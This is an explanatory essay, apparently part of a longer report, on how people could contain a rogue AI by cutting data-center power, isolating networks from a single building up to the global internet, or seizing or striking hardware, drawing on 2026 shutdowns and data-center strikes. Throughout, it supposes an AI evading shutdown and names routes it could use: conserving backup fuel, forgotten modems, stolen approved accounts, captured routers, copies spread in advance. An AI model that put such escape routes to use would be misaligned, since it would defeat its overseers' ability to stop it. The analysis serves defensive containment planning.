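Five percent of 20 megawatts is 1 megawatt. At the earlier estimate of 13 to 26 kilowatts per copy, including cooling, 1 megawatt could run roughly 40 to 75 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2. A small set of chips could therefore outlast a blackout of several weeks.

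Real generators are less efficient at low load. Suppose the site has ten 2-megawatt generators, each burning a tenth as much fuel when idling as at full load, with fuel use rising linearly in between. The fuel would last about 14 days with all ten running at 5% load, or about 36 days with one running at half load and the other nine off. So the fuel could still last for most of the 40 days if someone can manage the generators well and move fuel between tanks. The leased cluster, which draws about half a megawatt, could run for about 60 days. By then fuel might not be the main limit, because diesel engines need fresh oil and filters every few weeks of continuous running, and long periods at light load foul them with unburnt fuel.

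All of this assumes that something has switched off the other 95% of the load. Otherwise, the other customers' servers would use up the fuel in the normal 48 hours. The landlord would have no reason to switch them off for the AI's benefit, and an AI that had only rented some racks couldn't do it. An AI that controlled the building's software might be able to, and a well-meaning operator might do it by turning off everything that didn't look essential.

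Refuelling could extend any of these times indefinitely. At full load, a 20-megawatt site burns about 130,000 litres of diesel a day, or roughly four tanker trucks, which police at the gate would almost certainly see. At 1 megawatt, one tanker would last about four days. Sending in an electrician would be quicker than waiting out a small load, which would require officials to watch the site continuously.

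### Data centers with their own power stations

Backup power keeps an AI running for a limited time after the grid fails. If the data center's regular supply is generated on site, cutting the grid connection may have no effect.

Developers are building it mainly because they can't get grid connections quickly enough. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports findings from the insurance broker Howden that data centers' demand for power in the United States has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the grid has grown by 2%. Howden estimates that if data centers kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid, up to 58% of their power would have to come from other sources. The estimate doesn't predict what companies will build.

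Much less on-site generating capacity is already running than the headlines describe. One of the best-known working examples is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data center partly with gas turbines. The county permitted 15 turbines, with a total capacity of 247 megawatts, in July 2025, when xAI had already been running turbines there for about a year.

Larger projects are under construction. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) reports that Caterpillar is installing 4,000 megawatts of gas generators for a campus in Utah, more than the city of Austin, Texas, uses. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants to power one Meta data center. Entergy owns those plants, so it could still disconnect the data center from them. TechRadar reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines.

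The biggest figures are for planned power plants. A company backed by former energy secretary Rick Perry wants to build a complex in Texas with four new reactors and three gas plants. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, McKibben cites 125,000 megawatts of planned gas plants in the United States. He also cites an estimate by the campaign group Urgewald that about 37% of the gas capacity proposed in the previous two years has links to data centers. Multiplying the two numbers wouldn't give a reliable total for data centers, since they may cover different places and periods. Many of the plants would also supply the ordinary grid, and some will never be built. McKibben calls the boom speculative.

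RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid projects need many of the same scarce components as the grid, particularly for generation. In RAND's example scenarios, supply disruptions would reduce the capacity available from grid-connected projects in 2030 by 7% to 31%, and the capacity available from on-site batteries and related equipment by about 8%. The same shortages would slow an AI's expansion if it needed a large new power supply, but they wouldn't affect chips that already had power.

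What people can still cut off depends on how the site makes its electricity.

Gas turbines need a pipeline, and so do most fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. A gigawatt of turbines running at 40% efficiency burns about 240,000 cubic metres of gas an hour. Storing much of that on site would require a large plant for liquefied gas, so the turbines would stop soon after the pipeline company closed its valve. Cutting off the fuel may therefore shut down a campus with its own gas turbines more easily than an ordinary data center with two days of diesel in its tanks, unless the campus also stores diesel for backup generators or can draw on the grid while the gas is off.

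A conventional nuclear reactor runs for 18 months or more between refuellings, so stopping its fuel deliveries wouldn't help in an emergency. But operators staff the control room around the clock and can shut the reactor down within seconds. An AI would need those operators to keep working for it, or need to replace them.

Solar panels with batteries need no deliveries, and an installation for a single copy of the AI could be fairly small. If panels average 20% of their rated output, a 26-kilowatt load needs about 130 kilowatts of panels, which would cover two or three tennis courts, and about as much battery storage as six electric cars to get through a 16-hour night. A cloudy winter would require several times more of both. A gigawatt campus would need about 25 square kilometres of panels, which people could easily spot and disconnect.

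The most extreme proposals would put data centers in orbit, because some orbits get almost constant sunlight. These projects are still experimental. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google has said it plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Nobody could reach an orbiting data center to unplug it. People could still command it to switch off if they controlled the command system, and they could refuse to exchange data with it from the ground. They could also wait for it to fail, since broken parts would be very hard to replace.

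Permits apply to almost everything built on the ground, but they work slowly. Officials can refuse a permit for a new turbine or attach conditions, such as a manual shutdown switch. Withdrawing a permit during an emergency would help only if the operator obeyed, and the turbines in Memphis ran for months without a permit. The breakers inside the building can cut off every kind of on-site power, so access to the site matters more when a data center relies less on the grid.

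### A few very large campuses

Companies are concentrating much of their new computing power in a few very large sites. OpenAI has announced plans for facilities that would need more than 30 gigawatts in total, more than New England has ever used at one time, according to an Atlantic article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In the article, Jesse Jenkins, a climate modeler at Princeton, calls the new campuses "the largest single points of consumption of electricity in history".

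This concentration helps people who want to stop a large AI operation. A gigawatt campus has power lines, turbines, cooling plants and a large staff, and everyone in the area knows where it is. It could run around 40,000 to 75,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2. If an AI needed that many copies to train a successor or run a large workforce, people could stop the whole effort by shutting down one site. Diesel wouldn't keep the campus running at full load for long, because that would take about 200 tanker trucks of fuel every day.

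But a partial shutdown would leave a lot running. One percent of a gigawatt is 10 megawatts, enough to run several hundred copies of the AI. The largest campuses can also best afford their own power stations, and smaller sites still exist alongside them. Concentrating computing power in large campuses makes it easier to limit what an AI can do, but helps much less with eradicating it.

### Electricity as a safety measure

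People concerned about AI safety have arguably neglected the power supply, concentrating mostly on models, developers and chips. Large data centers also depend on transformers, grid connections and cooling plants. These are hard to hide and slow to move, and utilities and regulators already supervise them. A manual breaker also tends to fail for different reasons than a software control. An AI might corrupt the monitoring program and the job scheduler in the same attack, but it would still have to deal with a padlocked switch.

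Much of the benefit could come before an incident. Developers of a new campus usually have to request a grid connection or permission to build their own generators. Authorities could require them to describe the backup power and demonstrate that staff can shut everything down, including the generators. An AI planning a seizure would then have to secure electricity, fuel and the cooperation of staff, as well as computers. It might need longer to prepare, which would give people more time to notice.

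Work to keep the grid reliable could also help officials cut power to an AI data center. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to write reliability standards for computing loads, with the first part due by the end of the year. Power Magazine reports that NERC's draft criteria cover sites with a total load of at least 20 megawatts, on a connection of at least 60,000 volts, that host at least 1 megawatt of computing. A small site in an office building would fall below the threshold. NERC has also asked grid planners to collect the settings of the sites' UPS units and protective devices. Engineers want this information to keep data centers from dropping off the grid during brief faults, but emergency officials could also use it to learn which backup systems they would have to overcome.

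Utilities have also persuaded computing companies to accept interruptions. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centers' demand by up to a gigawatt at critical times. In Québec, the public utility can order cryptocurrency miners on a special rate to cut their use to 5% of their recent peak, with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. These arrangements work because the customer cooperates and a reduction is enough. Leaving a rogue AI with even 5% of its power would be too much, as the fuel example shows.

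The strongest objection is that people have the most control over electricity at the sites that are easiest to find, and an AI can leave those. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can restart elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order. The Indian Express (2026) similarly says that cutting power at one site would not be enough, because companies run their AI systems across many data centers around the world. Both objections seem right for small copies and for the scattered agent. They are weaker for an AI that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, because few other sites could run it.

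Another objection is that the advantage won't last. *AI takeover failsafes and their counters seeking input*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that cutting energy will stop working once machines can maintain solar arrays or other power sources without human labour, which it estimates is 10 to 20 years away. This is one person's estimate, and the timing depends mostly on progress in robotics. Until then, even an off-grid site needs human workers, some of whom will have access to the electrical room.

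Shutdown equipment also creates risks. Hackers or a rogue AI could use a remote switch to black out data centers that hospitals and banks rely on, and a government could use it against a company it disliked. A switch that works only by hand from inside the building would avoid most of the hacking risk, but someone would have to be there to use it.

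## Can an AI be cut off from the network?

Disconnecting an AI from the network is a milder measure than cutting its power. The servers keep running, but nothing they compute can leave the building. Investigators can examine the machines while they run, and if the alarm was false, technicians can plug the cables back in. The main difficulty is that data center owners usually pay for several internet connections, so that if one fails the others keep them online.

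### One building

A large data center typically has fiber-optic cables entering on two or more sides, so a single accident can't take it offline. The cables end in a room where network companies connect their lines to the landlord's and customers' equipment. Some lines lead to the public internet. Others are private links that bypass it and run straight to a customer's office or a cloud company. Engineers often keep a modem on the mobile network so they can repair a router when the main lines are down. Contractors who look after the cooling or the alarms may have installed their own modems. A satellite terminal can provide another connection wherever there is power and a clear view of the sky.

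Staff can block most of this traffic within minutes by changing the routers' settings. But an AI that has captured the administrator accounts could reverse the change, and people can overlook gaps in a software block. OpenAI's agents, for example, were soon back on the internet after the repairs of July 2026. Unplugging the fibers is more reliable, because software can't plug them back in. Modems are harder to deal with, because someone has to find each one or persuade the mobile companies to switch off the nearby masts, which would also stop the neighbours from making emergency calls.

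Outsiders usually can't get a complete list of a building's connections. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, studied how often supposedly independent internet routes pass through the same physical places. They say that only the network companies normally know every conduit and building a route depends on. In one of their examples, a company buys a backup line from a second provider, and one excavator cuts both lines because both providers lease fiber in the same trench. A shared trench would make a building easier to isolate, but nobody could count on finding one. Tracing every cable from the AI's racks to where it leaves the building is safer.

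One missed path matters because an AI can give orders in text, and a page of plain text is only about 3 kilobytes. A terabyte of weights is about 300 million times as much. If the AI had a connection to itself, it could send roughly this much:

| Connection | Assumed speed | Pages of text per minute | Time to copy a terabyte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older satellite phone | 2.4 kilobits per second | 6 | More than 100 years |
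| Mobile modem | 10 megabits per second | 25,000 | 9 days |
| Office fiber line | 1 gigabit per second | 2.5 million | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Data-center fiber link | 100 gigabits per second | 250 million | 80 seconds |

Copying the AI over a forgotten modem would be slow, but the modem would be fast enough for the AI to give orders. It would take about three minutes to carry the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged if they averaged 3 kilobytes each, though some of the files were probably larger.

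If staff do close every path, the AI can't send out new copies, log in to outside accounts, or give instructions to people and machines elsewhere. The copies in the building keep running as long as they have power, and they can still operate anything they control on the local network, such as the cooling system or the door locks. Copies that left earlier and outside agents that already have instructions also carry on.

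The effect of disconnecting the water company from the internet would depend on where its AI runs. If the AI runs in a distant cloud data center, cutting the connection immediately separates the AI from the pumps. If it runs on servers in the same building as the pump controls, it loses contact with the outside world but keeps running the pumps until staff cut the local link too.

### A whole country

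When copies of an AI run on thousands of machines, responders can't visit every building in time, so they might have to cut off whole regions from the internet. Governments have done this many times, usually to control their own citizens. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), a review for the network company Cloudflare, counts ten shutdowns in Sudan in 11 days of April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours. Iraq had three in June, each lasting about 90 minutes. Both governments were trying to prevent cheating in national exams.

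A few hours offline would do little to stop an AI that was prepared to wait, but might be enough if the AI systems weren't resisting. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents from accidental ones, in which many AI systems may interact too fast for people to supervise. He expects an accidental incident to stop once people break the links between the systems, and he recommends automatic measures similar to the trading halts on stock exchanges. An adversarial AI would adapt to the shutdown, so people would have to maintain the shutdown until they had dealt with the AI.

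Uganda's shutdown lasted longer. The authorities ordered mobile companies to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. on 13 January 2026, before a presidential election. According to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), the country's traffic fell to almost nothing and stayed there for about four days. Domestic traffic at the national exchange point, where local networks connect, fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. That remaining gigabit per second would still be plenty for copying an AI if a single user could have all of it.

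Iran's shutdowns in 2026 were much longer. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the first one from public measurements. Iran's international traffic has long passed through two main gateways, and the government reportedly has some form of control over all the major telecom operators. The authorities still needed more than two hours on 8 January to stop nearly all traffic. They mostly left the country's addresses on the internet's routing maps and blocked traffic at the edge of the network. At first they also cut the domestic network. About 3% of the connections that researchers test from outside still responded, which may have been a measurement error or access reserved for officials.

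The second shutdown began on 28 February, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 88 days. Cloudflare measured traffic at well under 1% of its previous level. Selected users could still reach approved sites, reportedly with special "white SIM cards". If a government did the same to contain a rogue AI, each exception could leave the AI a way to connect, and it might need to steal only one approved account.

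When a shutdown in June 2025 cut Iran's international traffic by about 90%, millions of Iranians kept partial access with help from groups that build circumvention tools, according to Aceto and colleagues. But most such tools stopped working in the first days of the January 2026 shutdown. That failure is fairly encouraging for containment, because it suggests that a thorough enough block can defeat skilled and motivated opponents. However, those opponents were mostly trying to give ordinary people usable access, while an AI might need to get only a few messages through and could look for ways out in many places at once.

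The cost of the Iranian shutdown is uncertain. Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* reports losses of more than $6 million a day over 2,093 hours offline, which comes to about $520 million. The article gives no source for the figure, which is probably far below the full cost because it amounts to only about 7 cents a day for each of Iran's roughly 90 million people. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) describes creators and freelancers who lost all their income, and reports that Tehran residents at times paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly 100 times the usual price. The war also damaged the economy, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the shutdown caused.

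Reconnecting was slow too. On 27 May traffic was back to 40% of its level before the shutdown. Ohlsen reports that it later rose as high as 90% before settling at about 59%, though partly because the government kept many restrictions.

Iran's government has cut the country off from the internet, but it already controlled the gateways and had practised for years. A country with hundreds of independent network companies would find it harder to do this quickly.

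### The global internet

The most extreme way to cut an AI off from the network would be to shut down the whole internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could do this at short notice, without waiting for other countries, to stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He considers three targets: the routing system, the name system, and the places where cables and networks meet. The paper also covers nuclear explosions in space and AI tools that would hunt the rogue one. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer says that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and that he wanted to know whether they could be done.

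The routing system determines how data gets from one network to another. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, whose routers announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. Neighbouring networks pass these announcements on using a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A small group of companies with worldwide networks, known as Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. Vermeer thinks nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if all of these providers withdrew their announcements at once.

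The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. There is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect the withdrawals and might automatically reverse them. As an alternative, Vermeer considers revoking a backbone company's certificates, which some networks use to check its announcements. This would make the company's addresses disappear, but only for the few networks that enforce the check.

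The name system, or DNS, converts names people can remember into the numeric addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root name servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. The root servers direct a computer to the servers responsible for endings such as ".com", which then direct it to the right website. Nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks the name system may be a more practical target than routing.

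But shutting down the root servers wouldn't have an immediate effect, because other servers around the world keep copies of earlier answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Even then, an AI that had saved the numeric addresses it needed could still use them. A failure in Germany on 5 May 2026 showed that computers can stay online when their names stop working. Ohlsen describes how the organisation that manages ".de" names replaced its cryptographic keys and began issuing invalid signatures. Servers that check the signatures then refused to look up any ".de" name, so German websites became unreachable for many people. The computers hosting those websites were still running, and a program that already had their numeric addresses could in principle have connected to them.

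Physical disconnection is the most robust method, because neither saved addresses nor rewritten routes can carry data through a cut cable. The main targets would be the exchange points, of which there are more than 1,000, and the undersea cables, which carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents and number more than 600, counting those active or planned. Vermeer says that disconnecting all the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Large companies also connect their networks to each other without using the public exchanges, through private fibers and even private undersea cables.

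It may not be necessary to disconnect most internet exchanges, because a few, including those in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London, São Paulo and northern Virginia, carry a very large share of the traffic. Vermeer judges that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. The remaining traffic would slow down but not stop, since data could still travel over smaller exchanges, private links, land cables and satellites.

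Sahoo and Acharya found some evidence of such groups of cables. They examined 68 undersea cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes. Depending on the route, between 31% and 100% of the possible pairs of cables come ashore within 25 kilometres of each other at some point, with two routes at 100%. Ten of the 11 pairs of cables known to have been damaged together in 2024 also meet this 25-kilometre criterion. On land, they found that 153 pairs of network operators share a single campus in Marseille, which is the number of pairs that 18 operators make. This doesn't show that a particular operator's traffic passes through the campus, but it suggests that a few well-chosen sites matter far more than you would expect from the total number of cables and exchanges.

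### Could an AI route around the damage?

Vermeer is pessimistic partly because he assumes a capable AI would find other ways to communicate. He is clearly right about the domain name system, since even a simple program can store a list of addresses.

The assumption is weaker for routing. Two copies can communicate only if every network between them forwards their data and the replies have a path back. An AI that had captured routers in enough small networks could perhaps link them into a chain. But the networks would have to be physically connected, and the AI would probably need to capture the routers before the shutdown, while it could still reach them. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might configure such routes easily. That seems plausible for connections within a city or a country, but less so for high-speed connections between continents, where there are fewer possible paths.

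If people physically cut an AI's network connection, it needs another one, however intelligent it is, but another is often available. For example, when a fiber cut took down one of Saint Lucia's largest network operators for most of a day in June 2026, Ohlsen found that the country's total traffic fell by only about 60%.

Bitcoin is a larger test case, with records spread over thousands of computers, called nodes, that keep in contact without a central operator. *Bitcoin Under Stress* (Wu and Neumueller, 2026) combined 11 years of data on the nodes with maps of undersea cables, and simulated cable failures to see when more than 10% of the nodes would lose contact. If cables failed at random, 72% to 92% of the links between countries had to fail, depending on the year, but 20% was enough if an attacker chose the most important cables. Disabling the five networks that hosted the most nodes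 (Hetzner, OVH, Comcast, Amazon and Google Cloud) required removing only about 5% of the internet's routing capacity.

So a planned attack would work far better than accidents of the same size, and going after hosting companies might work better than cutting cables. Losing 10% of nodes is a sensible measure of trouble for Bitcoin, but people trying to contain a scattered agent would need to disconnect a far larger share of its copies. The figures also exclude nodes that use Tor, which make up about 64% of the total. Wu and Neumueller argue that these would keep working even if all the others disappeared. This may be too optimistic, since nobody knows where the Tor nodes are and some could be on the same hosting companies' servers.

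A Bitcoin node that loses its connections simply tries others. This takes no intelligence, so an AI wouldn't have to be very capable to do as well. But Bitcoin needs little bandwidth, because it adds only a couple of megabytes of new records about every ten minutes. An AI could coordinate its copies with about as little, but it couldn't spread quickly or train a successor at that rate.

### Who would suffer more from a patchy internet?

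A slower internet would help people most by limiting the AI's growth, since copying the weights could take days instead of hours. The AI also couldn't hack machines that were out of its reach. If the internet broke up into poorly connected regions, teams in each region could clean their own machines with less risk that copies elsewhere would reinfect them. With less traffic overall, they could also inspect a larger share of it.

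Uniformly bad connections, however, may hinder people more than programs. In early January 2026, before Iran's full shutdown, local disruptions and slowdowns made connections unreliable. Aceto and colleagues report that apparently human traffic fell to about 35% of its peak, while automated programs' share grew. They suggest that people gave up on pages that wouldn't load, and that the poor connections affected programs much less. This is only weak evidence of how AI agents would cope, because one of those days was a national holiday and most of the programs were presumably ordinary ones such as web crawlers.

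People would also need the internet to fight the AI. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, and that people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet. Engineers use the internet to operate routers and power equipment remotely, to send each other software repairs, and often to make phone calls. When Facebook accidentally disconnected its own network in October 2021, the failure also disabled many of the tools its engineers would normally have used to fix it. They had to travel to the data centres, and the outage lasted about six hours, even though they knew what had gone wrong, had no opponent, and the rest of the internet was still working.

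A selective shutdown might avoid some of this, because people would decide who stayed connected. Iran has built such a system for political control. Aceto and colleagues describe a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce in which applicants for international access had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address, and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. An AI couldn't pass an in-person check itself, but it could bribe or deceive someone who had passed, or hack that person's computer.

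## Could police or armed forces seize or destroy the hardware?

To get their machines back, the owners usually need somebody to go to the building, because disconnecting an AI from the network doesn't return the hardware. The options range from sending a technician with a key to detonating nuclear weapons in space. The more destructive options need less cooperation from whoever holds the building, but leave the owners less to recover. The times below are rough estimates, counted from when people know where the hardware is.

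| Option | What it needs | Time | What it leaves intact | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry with the operator's consent | A cooperative owner or landlord, and a technician | Minutes to hours | Nearly everything | Leased cluster, water company |
| Police seizure | A warrant, officers and computer specialists | Hours in an emergency, or months if police still have to gather evidence | The building, and other customers' machines if police choose carefully | Leased cluster with an unwilling landlord |
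| Military occupation | Troops, control of the surrounding area, and engineers | A day or more at home, much longer abroad | Most of the hardware, unless the fighting damages it | A large site whose operators protect the AI |
| Sabotage | Access to the equipment, or detailed knowledge of it | Often months of preparation | Often the chips and drives | Leased cluster in a country that won't help |
| Air or missile strike | Exact coordinates, and weapons within range | Hours to days | Sometimes part of the site | The same, as a last resort |
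| HEMP | Nuclear warheads, and missiles to carry them | Hours or less, if the weapons are ready | Possibly the servers in shielded buildings | Proposed for the scattered agent |

### Going in

If the cluster is leased, the landlord's technicians already have physical access to it. Three hundred chips fill 38 servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each, so the cluster weighs about five tonnes. A crew could load it onto a truck in a day. Removing only the drives would be quicker, and the landlord could then wipe the drives and rent the servers out again.

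Investigators may want technicians to leave the servers running at first, because a server's working memory is lost when the power goes off, and it may contain passwords or encryption keys that would lead to copies of the AI elsewhere. American agents had a similar problem in 2013 when they arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road. They staged a quarrel in a San Francisco library to grab his laptop while it was still unlocked. With a rogue AI, the safest order is probably to disconnect the servers from the network, copy their memory, and then cut the power.

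If the landlord refuses, or is working with the AI, police will probably need a warrant. In September 2019, several hundred German officers raided CyberBunker, which rented out servers in a former NATO bunker, largely to criminals. They seized hundreds of servers. The investigation before the raid took nearly five years and was a bigger obstacle than the bunker's walls, even though few private data centers are better protected.

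Police can also take too much. In 2011, FBI agents went to a data center in Virginia to seize one customer's equipment and took three racks that also held dozens of other customers' servers. Several unrelated websites went offline.

Seizing servers works less well when the software is also on many other machines. In January 2021, police in eight countries took control of hundreds of servers behind Emotet, a network of hacked computers that criminals used to spread malicious software. The police then used those servers to send the hacked computers an update that removed Emotet's software. Emotet was back about ten months later, even though the operation was probably close to the best that police could do against an agent spread across many machines.

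The water company would need little help from police, because it owns its servers and wants engineers to come in. Its difficulty would be keeping the water safe while they work.

### Occupation and sabotage

Armed forces might occupy a large data center campus if its operators were protecting the AI and the hardware was too valuable to destroy. Soldiers could guard the gates and turn away fuel trucks, but they would need electricians and network engineers to do much more. When Russian forces occupied Kherson in Ukraine in 2022, they relied on local internet companies to redirect the city's traffic through Russia. Occupying a data center abroad would usually mean invading the country where it is located.

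Saboteurs don't have to reach the servers, because damage to the power equipment or cooling can disable a site whose servers still work (Mint, *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, 2026). In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and repairs took almost a month. The same attack on a data center's transformers would only make it switch to its backup generators. The cooling is probably a better target, because the equipment that releases the heat has to be outdoors or open to the air, and generators can't replace it.

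However, an AI that needs only one rack might keep running on whatever cooling remained. The drives would also survive, which would help investigators but leave the weights available to anyone who repaired the site.

Sabotage through software can reach places where human agents can't go. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009 while showing the operators normal readings. It took years to develop, and Iran had replaced most of the centrifuges within months. A similar operation could delay an AI project but is much less suitable for an emergency, and an AI might notice false readings more readily than the plant's operators did.

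### Strikes on data centers in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS said a drone also came down near one of its Bahrain sites and damaged it. Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers support its enemies' armed forces, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes these as the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure.

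The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and firefighting caused water damage. AWS said in a status update on 1 March that the fire department had cut the power to one of the UAE sites, including its generators. The power cut would have stopped an AI running there even if the drones had missed the servers.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three groups of data centers, called zones, which are up to 100 kilometres apart. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, which defeated the standard recovery plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 AWS services went down in the region. But WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data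 centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the disruption stayed local, whereas faulty software at AWS has caused outages around the world.

Many customers recovered within days by moving their services to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* lists several companies that were soon running again, including the delivery company Talabat and the ride-hailing company Careem. The app of ADCB, a large bank, was still down. AWS customers couldn't reliably retrieve files they had stored before the strikes. EnterpriseAM moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand from copies in its office.

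The buildings did much worse. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, as Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports. After trouble in a second zone in April, the whole region became unavailable, though most customers had already left. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers could not access data they had stored only there, and AWS said it would next update them on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had rebuilt their operations elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy, according to an AWS statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

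So a few drones can put a data center out of use for more than six months, while the software that ran there can be running again within a week. An AI with a copy of its weights and a working account in another region would be in roughly Careem's position. If its only copy was in the lost zone, it would be in the position of the customers who had no backup.

Later strikes in Iran, Ukraine and Russia had similarly uneven results. Sharif University of Technology (2026), in Tehran, said that an American-Israeli airstrike on 6 April destroyed its computing center and decades of research data. Arab Times (2026) reports that, according to a professor there, all the university's web services were down. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, but affected only about one customer in 20. MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland,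 Czechia and Slovakia for such a situation, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. One of them, a campus in Kaluga, covers about 130,000 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports the drone maker's claim that the drones disabled several of the site's modules. Even if that claim is true, much of the campus may have been untouched. The site's design capacity is 63 megawatts, and 1% of that could run roughly 25 to 50 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.

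The first of the Yandex strikes, at Sasovo, caused power problems in one zone of the company's cloud but no obvious widespread outage in its consumer services, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. As the attacks continued, they disrupted email, payments and navigation. Two of the sites were still off about a week after the first strike, the researcher Oleg Shakirov told the Armenian news site Mitk (2026). He said Russia would have to import most of the replacement equipment despite sanctions and high world demand. Destroying chips therefore hurts owners who can't easily buy more, which would often include a rogue AI.

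Missiles can destroy data centers more thoroughly than drones can. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that a Russian ballistic missile hit a data center belonging to the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup on 19 October, and that the company said it could not restore the site.

Accidents have done about as much damage. In 2021 a fire at the French company OVHcloud's campus in Strasbourg destroyed one data center and part of another. Firefighters needed about three hours to cut the electricity, partly because the site had no single cut-off switch. In 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon took 647 public systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup.

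These cases are good evidence that data centers are fragile, but none of the attackers had to make sure that nothing survived. After a strike, it may be hard to tell whether any drives survived in the rubble or whether someone removed some the day before. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is much harder to carry away than a drive that holds a terabyte of weights.

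### Hardware in another country

If the host country agrees, its police can enter the building as they would in a domestic case. The paperwork is usually slow. A 2013 review for President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for legal help. Governments would presumably move faster for a rogue AI if they believed the evidence, and the host would have its own reasons to want the AI gone.

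If the host refuses, the only options left are sabotage and force. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák told Mitk that under the law of war, a data center is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. RUSI adds that the military benefit must outweigh the harm to civilians. It is unclear how a state would apply these tests to an AI that no army controls, running in a country the state isn't at war with.

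Finding the right building would also be hard. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each one's software runs, and they can move software between sites with little interruption. An attack could destroy a building the AI was no longer running in, along with a lot of other people's data.

### Sabotage between rival states

Some researchers think governments should be ready to attack AI projects much earlier, before anyone has lost control of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power could safely let a rival build an AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone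 else or lose control of it and put every country in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from racing ahead.

The possible attacks start with covert operations that spoil a training run, then escalate to other cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM therefore already describes relations between AI powers, whether or not they have adopted it as policy. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states agree on what would trigger each level of attack, let each other see into their data centers, and build them far from cities.

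The strikes of 2026 mostly support the claim that data centers are easy to attack physically. These sites are large, can't move, and have little protection from the air. But the strikes don't show that a state could stop a well-defended AI project, since the attackers hit commercial sites during wars that had already begun.

Critics' most basic objection to MAIM is that it requires a state to attack first, over something its rival might do later, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centers could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Starting with covert sabotage reduces this danger but also weakens the deterrent, because the victim may not know who did it or why.

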